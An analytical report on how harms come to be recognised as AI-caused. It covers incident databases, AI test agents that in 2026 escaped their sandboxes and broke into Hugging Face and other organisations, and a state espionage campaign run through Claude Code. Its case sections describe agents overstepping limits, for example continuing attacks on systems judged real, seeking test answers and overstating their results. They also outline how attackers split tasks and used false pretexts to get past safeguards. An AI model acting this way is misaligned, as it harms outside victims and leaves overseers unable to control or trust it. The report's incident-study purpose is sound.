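# How detection and attribution decide which disasters are recognized as caused by AI

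## How a harm comes to be counted as caused by AI

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system contributed to harm to people, property or the environment. Few laws require anyone to report these incidents publicly, so most of what researchers know about them comes from news articles collected by volunteers and software. A harm enters the record only if someone notices it, finds that an AI system contributed to it and makes that finding public.

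How likely a harm is to be recognized as caused by AI depends on the field. In the United States, operators of self-driving cars must report certain crashes to a federal regulator. But someone who loses money to a cloned voice over the phone may never learn that the voice was synthetic. The first serious AI disaster the public hears about may therefore not be the first to happen.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses press reports to reconstruct how a harm in Westfield, New Jersey, came to be recorded as an AI incident. During the summer of 2023, fake nude images of girls at the local high school, reportedly made with AI, circulated among students. The school learned of it in October. One parent wrote to the others to demand a better response, a group of parents wrote up their dealings with the school, and the police opened an investigation. The police had no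 image to work from, and the evidence was that some students and staff had reportedly seen the pictures in private group chats. The town council acknowledged the affair, British outlets covered it, and it became Incident 597 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. The entry identifies neither the AI system's developer nor its deployer (whoever put it to use). The same harm might have gone unrecorded if the parents had kept quiet.

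### Six filters

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, picture the way into a public database as a funnel with six filters. With the Westfield case beside them, they are:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone can notice it. Students saw the images.
2. Attribution: someone recognizes the harm as an AI harm. Here that rested on testimony.
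3. Recording: someone makes a record and it survives. The images apparently did not, but the parents' letter and report did.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it, in this case journalists.
5. Capture: the people or software behind a database pick up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A harm is recognized when the public accepts that AI caused it or helped to cause it, even if the harm never enters a database. Recognition depends most on detection, attribution and disclosure. A field's recognition probability is the share of AI-caused harms in that field that are ever recognized.

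Losses compound across the six filters. If 70% of the harms that reach each filter get through it, about 12% (0.7 to the sixth power) reach the database. If 90% get through each filter, 53% reach it. A field that does moderately better at every stage therefore has more than four times the coverage.

The multiplication is exact as long as each percentage refers to the harms that passed the earlier filters. Multiplying six average rates instead assumes that the filters are independent, which they probably are not, since a harm to a rich, English-speaking victim with a lawyer is more likely to pass nearly every one. This correlation can make the record both more complete and more skewed than the average rates suggest. Suppose half of all harms are conspicuous and pass each filter 95% of the time, while the other half are obscure and pass 45% of the time. The average rate is still 70%, but about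 37% of all harms reach the database, three times what multiplying the averages would predict, and 99% of the entries concern conspicuous harms.

The filters can also apply out of order. For example, a news story about one case can show other victims what to look for, so that disclosure comes before detection.

The recognition lag is the time from a harmful event to its public recognition as an AI harm. The closest thing to a general measurement is in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which merged three databases into 9,001 incidents. Among incidents with both dates known, the date under which a database lists the incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from 5 to 485 days. This gap is only a proxy for the recognition lag. *Whose Risks Count?* dates a harm to 1 January when only the year is known, which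 lengthens some gaps. More worryingly, the median excludes harms that nobody has recognized yet, which hides the longest lags.

### Three questions inside attribution

People who argue about whether AI "caused" something are often answering different questions:

- Did an AI system contribute to the events that led to the harm, whether or not it was the main cause? (This is AI involvement.)
- Would the harm have happened without it?
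- Which system was it, and which organization was responsible for it?

Suppose a thief emails a forged invoice to a small firm and the bookkeeper pays it. Police seize his laptop and find that an AI model wrote the email, so AI was involved. But he had written such emails himself for years, and about as many firms paid, so this firm would probably have lost the money anyway. He ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so its developer can't see how it is used. He has since deleted it and can't remember which one it was, so nobody knows which system wrote the email. A newspaper could fairly report an AI-assisted fraud, and an economist could fairly leave the loss out of a tally of the damage AI has added.

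The hardest question is what would have happened without the AI system. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) draw on their experience running the database and accept that this may be impossible to answer. Nobody can rerun the event without the AI system. The big databases sensibly require less evidence, so a car on Autopilot that hit a parked fire truck can appear in the same list as a fraud in which software may only have polished the wording.

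Even in cases that pass all six filters, it is often unclear who is responsible. Of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 1,706 list no organization as the system's provider or deployer. Richards and colleagues found that 9.4% of entries in the AI Incident Database had no known developer and no known deployer, and that 80% of those involved deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio that imitate real people). When both parties are known, each can blame the other. After a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could tailor the model themselves.

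Sources disagree even about who counts as a "deployer." In April 2026, hackers used conversations with Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. The AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers, while Allmendinger and colleagues, who follow the definitions in the EU's AI Act, list only Meta.

### Who holds the evidence

Traceability is how far an investigator can establish AI involvement from surviving records and physical evidence. It depends largely on logs, which record what a system was asked, what it answered and what it did.

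| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | The company that runs the model on its own servers | Which account asked for what, and what came back | No such log exists when someone runs an open-weight model privately |
| Deployer's logs | The hospital, carmaker, army or shop that put the system to use | What the system did in this case, and sometimes what staff did next | Too little detail, or a deployer that prefers silence |
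| Traces on the victim's systems or devices | The victim, the police, hired investigators | How an intrusion or a conversation unfolded | A malicious command can look the same whoever, or whatever, wrote it |
| Marks in the output, such as watermarks or file data | Anyone with a copy | That a generator made an image or text, perhaps which one | Some generators add no marks, and editing can strip them |
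| Testimony | Users, staff, witnesses, culprits | What people did with the system and why | Poor memory, lies, or nobody willing to talk |

A victim usually has proof of the harm, while proof that AI was involved tends to be held by a developer, a deployer or a culprit, each of whom may have reasons not to volunteer it. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported 33 of them (1.7%) in those filings. The filings are written for investors, and a firm may have acknowledged an incident elsewhere. But the AI Incident Database has also tried to collect official responses from developers and deployers since 2023, and Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the 163 reports tagged as responses were not official responses. Many recorded how victims, parents or legislators had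 reacted.

Even with access to the logs, investigators may be unable to tell whether AI caused a harm. Paeth and colleagues point out that logs can record too little to monitor a system adequately, and that someone can destroy or corrupt them. Users can also customize a system so much that its developer no longer knows how it was set up. The researchers conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps.

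### Missed and false attribution

When a harm caused by AI isn't attributed to AI, it is recorded as something else. This probably happens often in financial cybercrime. Verizon, a US telecoms company that publishes a yearly report on data breaches, counted 1,300 confirmed breaches in finance and insurance between November 2024 and October 2025. For the same twelve months, Mengesha and colleagues found two entries in the AI Incident Database on AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms. The two counts cover different categories (Verizon's includes firms of every size), so the gap between them doesn't measure how many AI-enabled breaches were missed. Mengesha and colleagues could find no source that sorts financial breaches by how far AI was involved. Victims and investigators detect and record these harms, sometimes in great detail, but don't attribute them to AI.

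Other harms are missed earlier, at detection. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can see the pattern or afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and eventually the lender replaces the model.

False attribution is the opposite error, blaming AI for a harm in which it played no causal part. The AI Incident Database is open to this error because its editors deliberately accept alleged harms. One entry concerns the magazine *Sports Illustrated*, which critics accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names. The publisher replied that an outside supplier had provided the articles and assured it that humans wrote them. The entry remains in the database with the dispute unresolved. Including such entries is reasonable for a catalogue of public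 concern, but they are a poor basis for saying what AI did. An organization may also find it convenient to blame software for a decision that its staff made.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because so many harms go unreported, a database that overcounts some incidents still gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That seems right for totals, but it is much less safe to use such a database to determine which field produces the first disaster, because a single false attribution can give the wrong answer.

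### How the two main databases fill up

The AI Incident Database relies on contributors to submit articles and on human editors to decide what counts as an incident. The editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Near harms include cases such as Uber's test cars running red lights. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, the database held 1,460 incidents drawn from 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of those submissions. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across rather than searching for them.

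The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor largely with software. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about AI events, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of a specified set of harms, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. When counted, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may record an article published a week after other coverage of the same event as a new event.

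The number of matches a search returns can differ widely from the number of people harmed. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database gave 12 matches, but the researchers' software estimated that those entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these came from two entries that summarized a wide pattern, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

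Some events are hard to count. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this is one incident or one for each family. It is also unclear when the algorithm entered the process, so the start date is a guess.

Researchers handle the OECD monitor's messy records differently. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), a study of 499 generative-AI incidents, excluded the monitor because of its automatic curation and broader definition. Allmendinger and colleagues kept it but screened each record for actual harm and an actual AI contribution, then merged duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents found only in the monitor.

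Cleaning the data cannot add incidents that the press never covered. Richards and colleagues, working from 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, describe two rounds of selection, in which journalists favour what is surprising or controversial and contributors then submit a very small fraction of what journalists publish, almost all of it in English. Seven entries concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and the researchers suspect that this number partly reflects the interests of a small group of editors. One prolific contributor said they stopped looking for more articles on a case once new ones added nothing or time ran out, so the number of articles under an entry does not show how much attention the case got.

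Li and colleagues add that a definition built around single events tends to exclude harms that accumulate over months or years. Allmendinger and colleagues note a bias towards large companies from the English-speaking world. The most useful description of the bias for comparing fields is Mengesha and colleagues' ranking of harms by how likely they are to be included. They rate an acute, novel, plainly AI-related harm to a vocal English-speaking victim in a regulated sector as likely to be included, and give a fatal self-driving crash as an example. They give a moderate chance to terrorism cases that authorities keep quiet for national security reasons, and a low chance to slow, diffuse harms in unregulated fields.

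### What a raw count measures

The number of recorded incidents equals the number of times people use the systems, multiplied by the rate of harm per use and the share of harms that are recorded. If the count for some kind of system doubles in a year, the system may have become twice as dangerous. The count could also double because use tripled, harm per use fell by half, and greater interest from journalists raised the recorded share by a third.

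Self-driving cars are one of the few fields where the factors can be separated, because operators must report crashes, which keeps the reported share fairly steady. US operators reported 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4, while the number of crashes nearly doubled. The mileage estimate is uncertain because it relies on industry figures and on milestones that the operator Waymo chose to announce, but the error would have to be large for the crash rate to have risen.

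For most other fields, nobody publishes an equivalent of the mileage. Mengesha and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing one kind of harm across two periods, so that a constant reporting bias cancels out. This doesn't work for comparisons between fields, because their reporting biases can differ. Suppose two fields have equal numbers of harms, but each filter lets through 90% in the first field and 70% in the second. The first field would have about four and a half times as many entries in the database, and a reader would take it for the more dangerous one. For the same reason, the order in which fields first produce a serious AI-caused disaster (the true order) can differ from the order in which the public comes to recognize such disasters (the observed order).

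## AI test agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had spent a weekend in its systems. It blamed an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own using tools such as a command line. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and its agents had reached the internet from a test environment that should have kept them off it. Over the next two months the public learned of similar accidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and of another break-in by an OpenAI agent.

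These cases are easy to compare because the harm was much the same each time, with an AI agent getting into someone else's computers. Yet public recognition took anywhere from five days to about eight months.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, with help from language models that search its security records for suspicious patterns. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery only to "earlier this week". The last attacker action in the company's reconstruction came on Monday 13 July, so it probably noticed on or around that day. The agents had been in its production systems since Saturday. One of the fixes it listed was an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which hints that the weekend had caused some delay.

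Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026) reprinted its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. In the summary, the company reported recovering about 17,600 actions that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. An animated replay by Hugging Face gives the exact total, 17,613.

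Many of these actions took place outside Hugging Face. The agents first took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base for the whole campaign. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base and matched them against the company's own records. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions achieved nothing.

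The damage was modest for such a deep intrusion. According to OpenAI's later count, agents ran code on 41 production workers (the units that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. But the only customer content they opened was five datasets, whose names suggested a link to the hacking tests the agents were taking. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the test answers.

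Hugging Face blamed an AI agent on 16 July because of how the intruder operated. It had carried out many thousands of separate actions from a swarm of short-lived machines, and its control channel kept moving itself between public services. Its software also appeared to build on a framework for AI agents that do security research. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a patient human with good scripts could produce the same pattern of activity, and Hugging Face hedged its claim about the framework. The agents' own logs were better evidence, and the company seems to have had them by then, since its post already mentions more than 17,000 recorded events.

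Hugging Face first gave the logs to commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reported that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped staff decode most of the commands that the agents had encrypted and finish in hours what Hugging Face estimates would usually take days. Few victims are so well equipped, and a hospital or a parts supplier with the same logs might well have concluded only that someone had broken in.

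Even Hugging Face could not determine whose agent it was. The model had run on someone else's servers, its commands had arrived through third parties' machines, and a log of commands may not show which model wrote them. The company considered whether it was a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model without any. Both guesses were wrong. OpenAI later attributed the attack mainly to an unreleased research model, and also to a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model running with reduced safeguards. Nobody had told either model to attack Hugging Face.

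An outside threat-intelligence company also had evidence of the agents' activity. The agents had stored tools and stolen files in public repositories on Hugging Face's own platform. The company's automatic monitoring found two of these repositories and retrieved 510 files, which the agents had uploaded over about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. The company described them in a sponsored article, SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had explained what they were.

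### How OpenAI traced the attack to itself

OpenAI's staff had already investigated problems in the same series of tests twice. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test in which agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline and blocked the route the agents had used, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

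Neither alert concerned Hugging Face, whose production systems the agents had not yet entered. OpenAI didn't notice when the agents entered those systems from 11 to 13 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's post, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, but the 17 July date in the later written report is probably more accurate.

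The alert that prompted OpenAI's response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It flagged odd behaviour inside OpenAI's research network, behaviour that OpenAI treats as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests that afternoon. On 20 July they searched files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, found login credentials for Hugging Face, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two, because its investigators had found that the attacker took them. It added that its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

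Each company held part of the proof. Hugging Face could show what the attacker did, and at some point it also had the server name. That name alone would have been weak evidence against OpenAI, since someone else might have hijacked the server. OpenAI could show what its agents had been doing but hadn't known that Hugging Face was a victim. The match depended on an unrelated alert and on Hugging Face's willingness to compare evidence with OpenAI.

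Most of this confirms an earlier Reuters report, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources said OpenAI had recognized its role only after Hugging Face's post, and that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the hack. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any when Reuters asked. The sources also gave a plausible reason for the delay: OpenAI often runs several tests at once, and they produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. A developer can therefore have a complete log of a harm for days before anyone reads it.

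Smaller victims probably learned of the break-ins later. OpenAI disclosed on 28 July that its models had got into four accounts on four outside services, and it promised to notify the owners, according to Forlini. In an earlier, unrelated run on 26 May, agents found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI included this in its August report, three months later.

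### Break-ins that came to light through searches

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own tests for the same problem. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic started the search on 23 July and by the next day had identified three break-ins, the earliest from April. It notified the victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The search covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic thought its Claude models could have reached the internet.

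Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. O'Neill and Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that none of the three had noticed, which is slightly too strong because Anthropic could hardly have known this about the organization it hadn't reached. Anthropic also missed the break-ins for up to about three months, and conceded that it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts.

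The methods used in the break-ins help explain the silence. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. In the most serious one, the simulated target shared its name with a real company's internet domain. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated target in four runs, found the real company and got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's production data. An intruder who guesses a weak password leaves a record that looks much like an employee logging in. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents had left a record of thousands of failed attempts.

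In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company. PyPI's security systems detected part of the harm and removed the package. But a malicious package doesn't show whether a person or a model uploaded it, and Anthropic connected this one to AI weeks or months later.

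Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it had used an AI agent to search the transcripts quickly, and that the agent had missed a set of test runs with internet access. Staff found the set in August only because they were gathering transcripts for METR, an organization that independently evaluates AI models. The first search therefore found at most three quarters of the break-ins.

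More disclosures followed. CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* in August, and The Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* in September. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, published by SBS News in September, reported that an agent had got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent got in on 18 June, and the Australian government received a report of it 84 days later, on 10 September.

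The table gives the dates for the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The lag is a range where only the month of an event is known.

| Break-in | Harm began | Discovery | Notice to victim | Publication | Recognition lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face noticed around 13 July; OpenAI found its role on 20 July | None needed for the break-in; OpenAI admitted its role on 20 July | 16 July as an AI attack; 21 July as OpenAI's | 5 days; 10 days until the public knew whose agent it was |
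| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | 23–24 July | 27 July, except for one victim it had not reached | 30 July | 91–120 days |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | Before publication | September | 213–272 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | September | 84–104 days |

If the count for Hugging Face starts on 9 July, when the agents were still working from outside, its two lags become 7 and 12 days. Both are still far below the 117-day median that Allmendinger and colleagues found across thousands of incidents, while the Anthropic and Medicare lags are close to or above it.

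Slow publication explains very little of the delay. In Anthropic's April case, the break-in went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, and the company published six days after finding it. Anthropic found the break-in within two days of starting to look, and it could have looked in April.

The July disclosures also show that publicizing one attack can lead to the discovery of others. The victims of Anthropic's agents learned what had happened to them because Hugging Face and OpenAI had published an account of a different attack. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, as many companies do after a breach, Anthropic might not have searched for incidents of its own that summer.

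### Whether to blame the staff or the models

Some experts call the Hugging Face intrusion a human failure because OpenAI's staff had switched off safeguards. If those experts are right, the intrusion may not belong in a list of harms caused by AI.

OpenAI had removed the filters that block hacking requests in its public products, and it deliberately runs tests like this one with reduced safeguards. Its staff had let tests continue after one alert and resume after another. OpenAI believes the guardrails in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Marley Smith, an intelligence specialist at the World Ethical Data Foundation, told Reuters that OpenAI had either left the agent unattended or not known how to contain it, and that both possibilities were alarming. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that most of the lessons are old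 ones, such as isolating anything that executes code and limiting what each credential can open. It describes the agent's speed and autonomy as new, but not its techniques.

Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, a program that graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988 and that spread across much of the early internet. Both were experiments that escaped. One difference is that Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's machines, while OpenAI's staff set their agents a test and the agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone choosing it as a target. This may matter a lot to a court deciding what OpenAI intended, but it matters less in judging whether the company was careless.

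OpenAI defends the missing safeguards by arguing that a test of what a model can do has to let the model do it. The company relied on the sealed environment to protect outsiders. That design is reasonable, but it left outsiders with no other protection if the seal failed, and staff knew by 5 July that agents had taken over a server inside the environment.

Human failure doesn't rule out an AI cause. The attack probably would not have happened without the reduced safeguards, but it certainly would not have happened without the agents, since nobody at OpenAI was trying to break into Hugging Face. It is hard to establish what would have happened without AI in the case of a forged invoice, but here the answer is very clear. People who call the intrusion a human failure are mostly making a claim about who should be held responsible. They can be right about that, and the intrusion still belongs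 in the record of incidents caused by AI.

It's also difficult to separate the model's conduct from the staff's. OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and both traits helped it get into Hugging Face. But people choose how to train every model, so a rule that excluded harms because they could be traced to a training decision would leave no AI harms to count.

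Anthropic's cases give some evidence that the outcome depends on the model as well as on human error. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test environments, left the environments connected to the internet even though Claude had been told they weren't. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it concluded that its target was probably real, although in two of its four runs it also wrongly concluded that the test's designers had included the company on purpose. Anthropic's most recent model stopped once it recognized that it was on the internet, O'Neill and Ghaffary reported. The exercises differed, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but similar mistakes by staff led to different behaviour from different models, which is hard to explain by the staff's mistakes alone.

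### Developers who do not search

Every break-in described here became public because a victim or a developer published it. There may be others that remain unknown because the developer never searched its tests for break-ins, or searched and didn't publish the results.

Only the victim can then start the process, and to do so it must notice the intrusion, work out that an AI agent was behind it, and be willing to publish. Hugging Face did all three, but it is an AI company and its intruder made thousands of noisy attempts. Even then, it needed OpenAI's help to learn whose agent it was. At least two of the victims of Anthropic's agents did not notice the intrusions. If Anthropic had never searched, they might have found the intrusions later and blamed an ordinary thief who had guessed a password.

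As a hypothetical example, suppose victims notice half of all such break-ins, recognize an AI agent in a third of those, and publish half of what they recognize. If a developer discloses nothing, the public hears of one in twelve of its break-ins. Now suppose another developer finds three quarters of its own break-ins, the most that Anthropic's first search can have achieved, and publishes all of them. If its disclosures are independent of the victims', the public hears of about 77% of its break-ins. With twelve break-ins each, the developer that disclosed would have about nine on its public record and the silent one would have one, so a reader comparing their records would wrongly trust the silent developer more.

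Checking only a small sample of runs would not help much either. Anthropic's first three incidents involved at least six of 141,006 runs. A developer that checked a random 1% of such runs would have about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. If it saw none, it could truthfully report that it had searched and found nothing.

Developers also have reasons not to look for break-ins by their own agents. A company that finds one has to decide whether to tell the victim, and it may expect lawsuits, calls for prosecution like Schneier's, or awkward questions from investors. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing when it disclosed its role, but by then it had little choice. Hugging Face had already published about the attack, the FBI had heard about it, and both companies held matching evidence. Anthropic's disclosure is more impressive because two of its victims had noticed nothing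 and no investigator is known to have been pursuing the company.

National rivalry could further discourage companies from disclosing attacks by their models. Schneier suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If developers and governments expect that reaction, a company whose model attacks a system in a rival country has a strong reason to say nothing, and the victim may never find out which country the agent came from.

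The known cases all come from four of the world's largest AI developers, which have security teams, stored transcripts and journalists watching them. Smaller companies, universities and state laboratories can also run hacking tests, often with open-weight models. At least one of their agents has probably escaped its test environment, but the number is unknown. The absence of reports from these groups is weak evidence that they are safer, because there would also be no reports if nobody had checked.

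## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a programming tool in which its Claude models write code and run commands. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group, which it labelled GTG-1002, was using the tool to break into other organizations. The public learned of the case on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic noticed the activity, from the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic gave no date for the first intrusion, so the full recognition lag is unknown.

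### How Anthropic found the campaign

The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The CyberScoop article *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by claiming that the group breached at least 30 organizations, which counts every target as breached.

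An operator entered a target into a framework the group had built. The framework split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators claimed to work for a legitimate security firm that was testing a client's defences. Each job looked harmless by itself, so Claude carried it out, using ordinary open-source security tools.

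Anthropic says it detected the campaign because the attack was sustained. A single request would have revealed little, but the company could see what the same accounts did over time. During the ten days it spent working out the campaign's scale, it banned accounts, notified affected organizations where it thought this appropriate, and coordinated with authorities.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post about the case, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. They approved the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of what to steal. The evidence for the 80–90% estimate is mostly the pace and volume of requests. Claude also took in large amounts of data and wrote little text, which suggests it was analysing stolen files itself rather than explaining them to someone.

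The company did not publish the calculation behind the figure, and its own examples don't quite match it. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on review. People accounted for only about 3–5% of the time spent on those steps, so the estimate probably includes other human work, such as choosing targets. It probably excludes building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that humans built it and that this was the hardest part.

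Klein thinks that without Claude, the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people. A state can usually find ten hackers, so some of these intrusions might have happened anyway, perhaps with fewer targets at once. In this case, it is much clearer that AI was involved than how much harm it added.

### The grounds for blaming China

Anthropic stated with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but its report gives no evidence for this. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The group also mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, and it appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

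The working hours are weak evidence, because they fit any office in the same time zone and a careful impostor could copy them. The holiday is more specific, but it is a single gap in activity. Overlapping infrastructure could be strong evidence, depending on what overlapped, but Anthropic has not published those details. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

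Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of tool odd. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would more naturally build its own tool than use an American model whose developer was likely to catch it. She suspected that the hackers wanted Washington to notice. That's possible, but Claude may simply have been the best tool available, and the cover story worked long enough to get the group into several targets. The public evidence makes it seem likely that a Chinese group was responsible, but readers have to take the state's role largely on trust.

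### What outsiders could check

Security companies that describe an attack often publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attacker used or the fingerprints of its files, so that other organizations can search their own logs for them. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that this left defenders with nothing to act on, and added that the group's techniques were all standard and detectable with existing defences. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it.

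That answers part of the complaint, because some outsiders could look for the group in their networks, although an organization without such an agreement could not. But even public indicators would have done little to test the claims about AI, because an internet address in a victim's log is the same whether a person or a model was using it.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for more relevant evidence. She noted that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, or how often people had to intervene. Answering her would require the prompts, examples of failures and a record of when each request arrived, all of which Anthropic has but did not publish.

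Anthropic originally reported in its shorter post that the attack made thousands of requests per second. The next day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is hundreds of times slower. Outsiders could have doubted the first figure, but only Anthropic had the data to correct it.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making Claude look capable, and its report recommends AI for cyber defence. But the company admitted that spies had got around its safeguards, and that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic would probably have left out these failures if it only wanted to promote Claude. It is reasonable to accept that the group used Claude heavily, and to treat the 80–90% figure as an estimate by an interested party.

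### Who ordered an attack and whether AI carried it out

Security researchers have long used "attribution" to mean finding out who was behind an attack. In a standard account, *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan divide this work into three levels. The tactical level covers how the attack worked technically, the operational level covers what the attackers did and what sort of group could have done it, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. Investigators combine evidence from all three, and their confidence in the result varies. How much effort they make depends partly on the political stakes.

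An investigator can work out whether an AI system carried out the attack by studying how it worked, without knowing who gave the order. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes someone who used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Amazon distinguished two AI tools, one that planned attacks and wrote code and another that helped the attacker move around inside networks. But Amazon described the attacker only as Russian-speaking and after money. The security company Trend Micro similarly found two groups using AI agents with the same tactics, and told them apart mainly because one worked in Spanish and the other in Portuguese.

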